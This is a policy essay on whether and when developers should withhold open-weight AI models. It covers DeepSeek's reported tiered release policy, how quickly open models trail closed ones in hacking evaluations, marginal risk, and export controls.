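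The survey also separates three ideas that the debate over open models often confuses. A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold combines what a model can do with the safeguards that would make this acceptable. A red line marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Capability thresholds and red lines differ more for closed models than for open ones, because few safeguards still work after a developer releases the weights. An ability that is manageable in a closed model may therefore be a red line for an open one.

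Risk thresholds are tied most directly to what regulators care about, but respondents pointed out that nobody has reliable methods for estimating the risks. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold.

It is still possible to draw a line. Lawmakers set an alcohol limit for drivers without knowing exactly how much alcohol makes a driver dangerous. Some AI models are also easy to classify. A small model that does badly on every test, even after determined retraining, is a good candidate for release, but a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon is not. For models in between, a developer can leave a safety margin by setting the limit for release below the level of capability it estimates to be dangerous.

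A safety margin below the danger level will keep some harmless models closed, and the less accurate the tests are, the wider it has to be. This may matter little if few useful models fall inside the margin, but it could matter a lot if many businesses want a model just below the danger level. Uncertainty about the line is therefore more an objection to claims that the policy has few drawbacks than to having a line.

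### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models, published a policy that uses both comparisons with other models and a safety margin. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It also tests candidates for open-weight release without the safeguards of its online service.

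The fullest account of the twelve-page document is by the journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, who describes three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open-weight model in the comparison group. DeepSeek may release the weights after its ordinary assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats that open-weight model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must compare its risks with the company's red lines, apply stricter safeguards and consider a staged release. Its ethics committee must approve.
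- **L3:** The model matches or beats the frontier models in the comparison group. DeepSeek may not release the weights unless its analysis shows, and its internal records document, a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

The document was gone from DeepSeek's website the day after publication, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) based on copies that users had saved. It is therefore uncertain whether the policy is still in force. The policy opens by stating that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, and it does not prohibit releasing frontier models as such.

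The policy is still notable because DeepSeek built its reputation on open release and has little commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers. But outsiders would find it hard to check. DeepSeek keeps the record of the safety margin internally, and its ethics committee is made up of its own staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. 程 reports that DeepSeek did commission an independent assessment of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results in November. Concordia also helped write the framework that DeepSeek takes its red lines from.

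观察者网 also reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced plans to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models, to limit the risks of releasing the weights. If this works, and users cannot easily train the abilities back in, a developer could release a model that is strong in most areas but stays below the threshold for hacking. The reduction would have to persist in tests after retraining, much like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

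DeepSeek's policy combines tiers that shift with what other models can do and red lines that mark fixed levels of danger. Its weak point is the L1 tier. Once another developer has published a stronger model, a DeepSeek model with a dangerous ability could enter L1, and DeepSeek would no longer have to compare it with the red lines before releasing its weights. Seger and colleagues would object that the ability is just as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could answer that attackers already have access to a stronger model.

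## Whether restriction works if capabilities spread anyway

Critics can extend DeepSeek's answer to any restriction on open release. If other developers will soon publish a model as capable as the one a company withholds, the company gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. But a short wait also means the restriction does less damage. If an equally capable open model arrives after five months, the clinics and researchers who wanted the weights wait only five months, as do attackers. The company may lose more than those five months, because people who would have used its model may have settled on the rival's.

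### How capabilities spread

The cost of matching an old model falls quickly. According to figures that Seger and colleagues cite, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell about tenfold in the 27 months to September 2022, halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost somebody else about $10 million to match after 27 months and $1 million after 54.

Newer estimates also show that followers can nearly match a leading model with much less computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months later, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many.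 It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments that precede a final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing on experiments than on final runs.

Developers who are behind can skip some of the leaders' experiments by copying their ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

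Distillation is a problem for Seger and colleagues' proposal because it works through the kind of access they recommend. A company that sells a model's answers is also selling training data. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from its use of Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Small distilled models also lose much of the original's ability. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. A developer can make distillation harder by serving only selected customers, but structured access then provides less of what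 openness would have.

Weights can also leak, as those of the first LLaMA did. Seger and colleagues expected this to happen often, since the files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to share without trace. The largest open models now exceed that size. Moonshot's newest, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Files that large would take longer to smuggle out of a company, but they would still fit on a single hard drive.

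Cheap training and distillation give the public a dangerous model only once somebody publishes the weights. A developer beyond the rule's reach can publish them as soon as it catches up with the restricted models, and in 2026 the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open models with that of earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks unaided. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was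 nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI did not tune the open models for these tests, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and it warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking. The open models had not matched the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the results don't show how soon one would.

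The open models were much cheaper to run. One attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

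*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models train harder for the public tests, which would make those tests understate the lag. Leading companies also don't release some of their best models, so open models are further behind the best models that exist than behind the best ones on sale.

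### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 could do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

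K3 set off the argument about banning Chinese open models that led to the industry's July 2026 letter. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time to distill Fable.

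AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The agencies also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

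K3 was therefore well behind the frontier. But it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Anyone with enough hardware could now download and run a model that sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it initial access.

### If the other developers held back too

All of these lags occurred while some capable developers were publishing their models freely. Epoch AI notes that the lag depends heavily on which companies choose to be open, and those choices can change. Baidu moved to open release after DeepSeek-R1, while Meta has backed away from it.

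Suppose four developers, A to D, reach a dangerous capability after 0, 5, 9 and 20 months, and each will publish its model unless something stops it. If only A withholds its model, the public gets the capability from B after 5 months. If B also withholds, the public waits 9 months for C's model, and if C does too, 20 months for D's. The wait could perhaps be even longer, since C and D would no longer have the open weights of A or B to learn from. But an observer who sees only A withholding would measure a lag of 5 months and might conclude that restriction achieves little, and B could say that withholding its own model would add only 4 months.

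### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) put the objection more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which focuses on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. That a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, for example, is weak evidence of marginal risk if a library book can explain it too. Under their framework, an assessor should identify the threat, establish how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then look for evidence that open models make it worse. The assessor should also consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish a marginal risk.

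By this standard, the hacking risk from K3 is only what it adds to the risk from GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download. K3 completes six more steps on average and occasionally completes the whole attack. That increase is real, but much smaller than it would be if attackers had no AI to begin with.

Risk can climb in small steps if people judge each release only against the last. Suppose ten models come out, and each makes attacks succeed 10 per cent more often than the one before. Every developer can say that its model adds little, but attacks now succeed 2.6 times as often as at the start. DeepSeek's L1 tier has the same weakness.

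The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer judging the effect of its own release should compare it with what is already available, because it can't withdraw anyone else's model. A regulator whose rule covers a series of ten releases should compare the tenth with the situation before the first, because the rule could have prevented the whole rise in risk. So a low marginal risk can be a good reason for one company to publish its model but a poor reason for a government to let every company do so.

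### What a delay is worth

Defenders of restriction mostly accept that capabilities eventually spread, but argue that a delay is still useful. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why there is usually such a delay. Cheaper training helps small developers catch up with old models, but it also helps the largest developers build new ones. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a group with $1 million can build what used to cost $10 million, and a company with $100 million can build what would have cost $1 billion. The large company is therefore likely to reach a dangerous capability some time before the small group can reproduce it.

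*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) proposes using the time before capabilities spread to prepare. It groups the measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For hacking, this could mean disconnecting critical machines from the internet, repairing software and keeping backups. AISI also describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, provided they have access to the best closed models.

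Whether a lag of four to seven months is enough depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If the lag is five months and a company can fix its software in two, it will be ready before attackers get an equally capable open model. A hospital that needs 24 months to replace old equipment will still be exposed for 19 months instead of 24.

Delaying the spread of AI capabilities should work well for software, and it mostly does for existing flaws, because defenders can repair them in the meantime. New flaws are harder to deal with. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so however long defenders had to prepare, every fix starts a new race to update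 users before they are attacked, and defenders have to deliver updates faster permanently.

Withholding a model can also deprive defenders of a tool. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than a typical hospital.

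Biology is much less favourable, as Amodei argues. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they still took nearly eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first approvals, and most of the world waited longer. Some defences, such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment, work against many pathogens, so governments can start on them before any model is dangerous. But these defences take years to build, so a few months' warning would do little for a government that has not already started. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

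### Who has to take part

A longer delay requires more developers to hold back, and American policy does not currently press American open-weight developers to do so. In August 2026 the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who say it covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models. Participation is voluntary even for the closed models. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government had no plans to publish the framework.

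The exemption makes some sense while American open models trail closed ones, because the government will probably have already tested a stronger model. Xinhua's sources say that open models may face review later if they become much more capable. But testing a closed model doesn't show what people could train an open one to do, and a review after release comes too late to keep the weights private.

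China may be moving toward restriction. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and listed preventing misuse among its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. It could therefore give Beijing some say over future releases of weights, although it seems designed to allow most of them. The draft and DeepSeek's policy suggest that Chinese restraint is possible, but neither commits a Chinese developer to withholding any particular model.

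Without such restraint, the United States can try to slow other countries' developers through export controls, which it has used on models as well as chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes the order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026. The order required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. An order like this could not switch off the copies of an open model that people already have.

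Controls on model weights can even encourage their publication. President Biden's AI Diffusion Framework also covered models that other countries trained on American-controlled hardware, but it exempted published weights. CSIS pointed out that this gave those countries an incentive to develop open models.

Chip controls act earlier, while a developer is still training its model. Epoch AI considers computing power the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It thinks export controls make the gap between American and Chinese AI unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, although Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud.

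A shortage of chips also gives a company a reason to release its model's weights. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing the weights could let other companies run K3 on their own machines. Chip controls may therefore both delay a Chinese model and make its developer more likely to release the weights.

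For now, an agreement to withhold the most capable models would need few members. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford to train frontier models. But if training costs keep falling as they did for GPT-3, within five years far more organisations will be able to match today's frontier models than any agreement is likely to cover.
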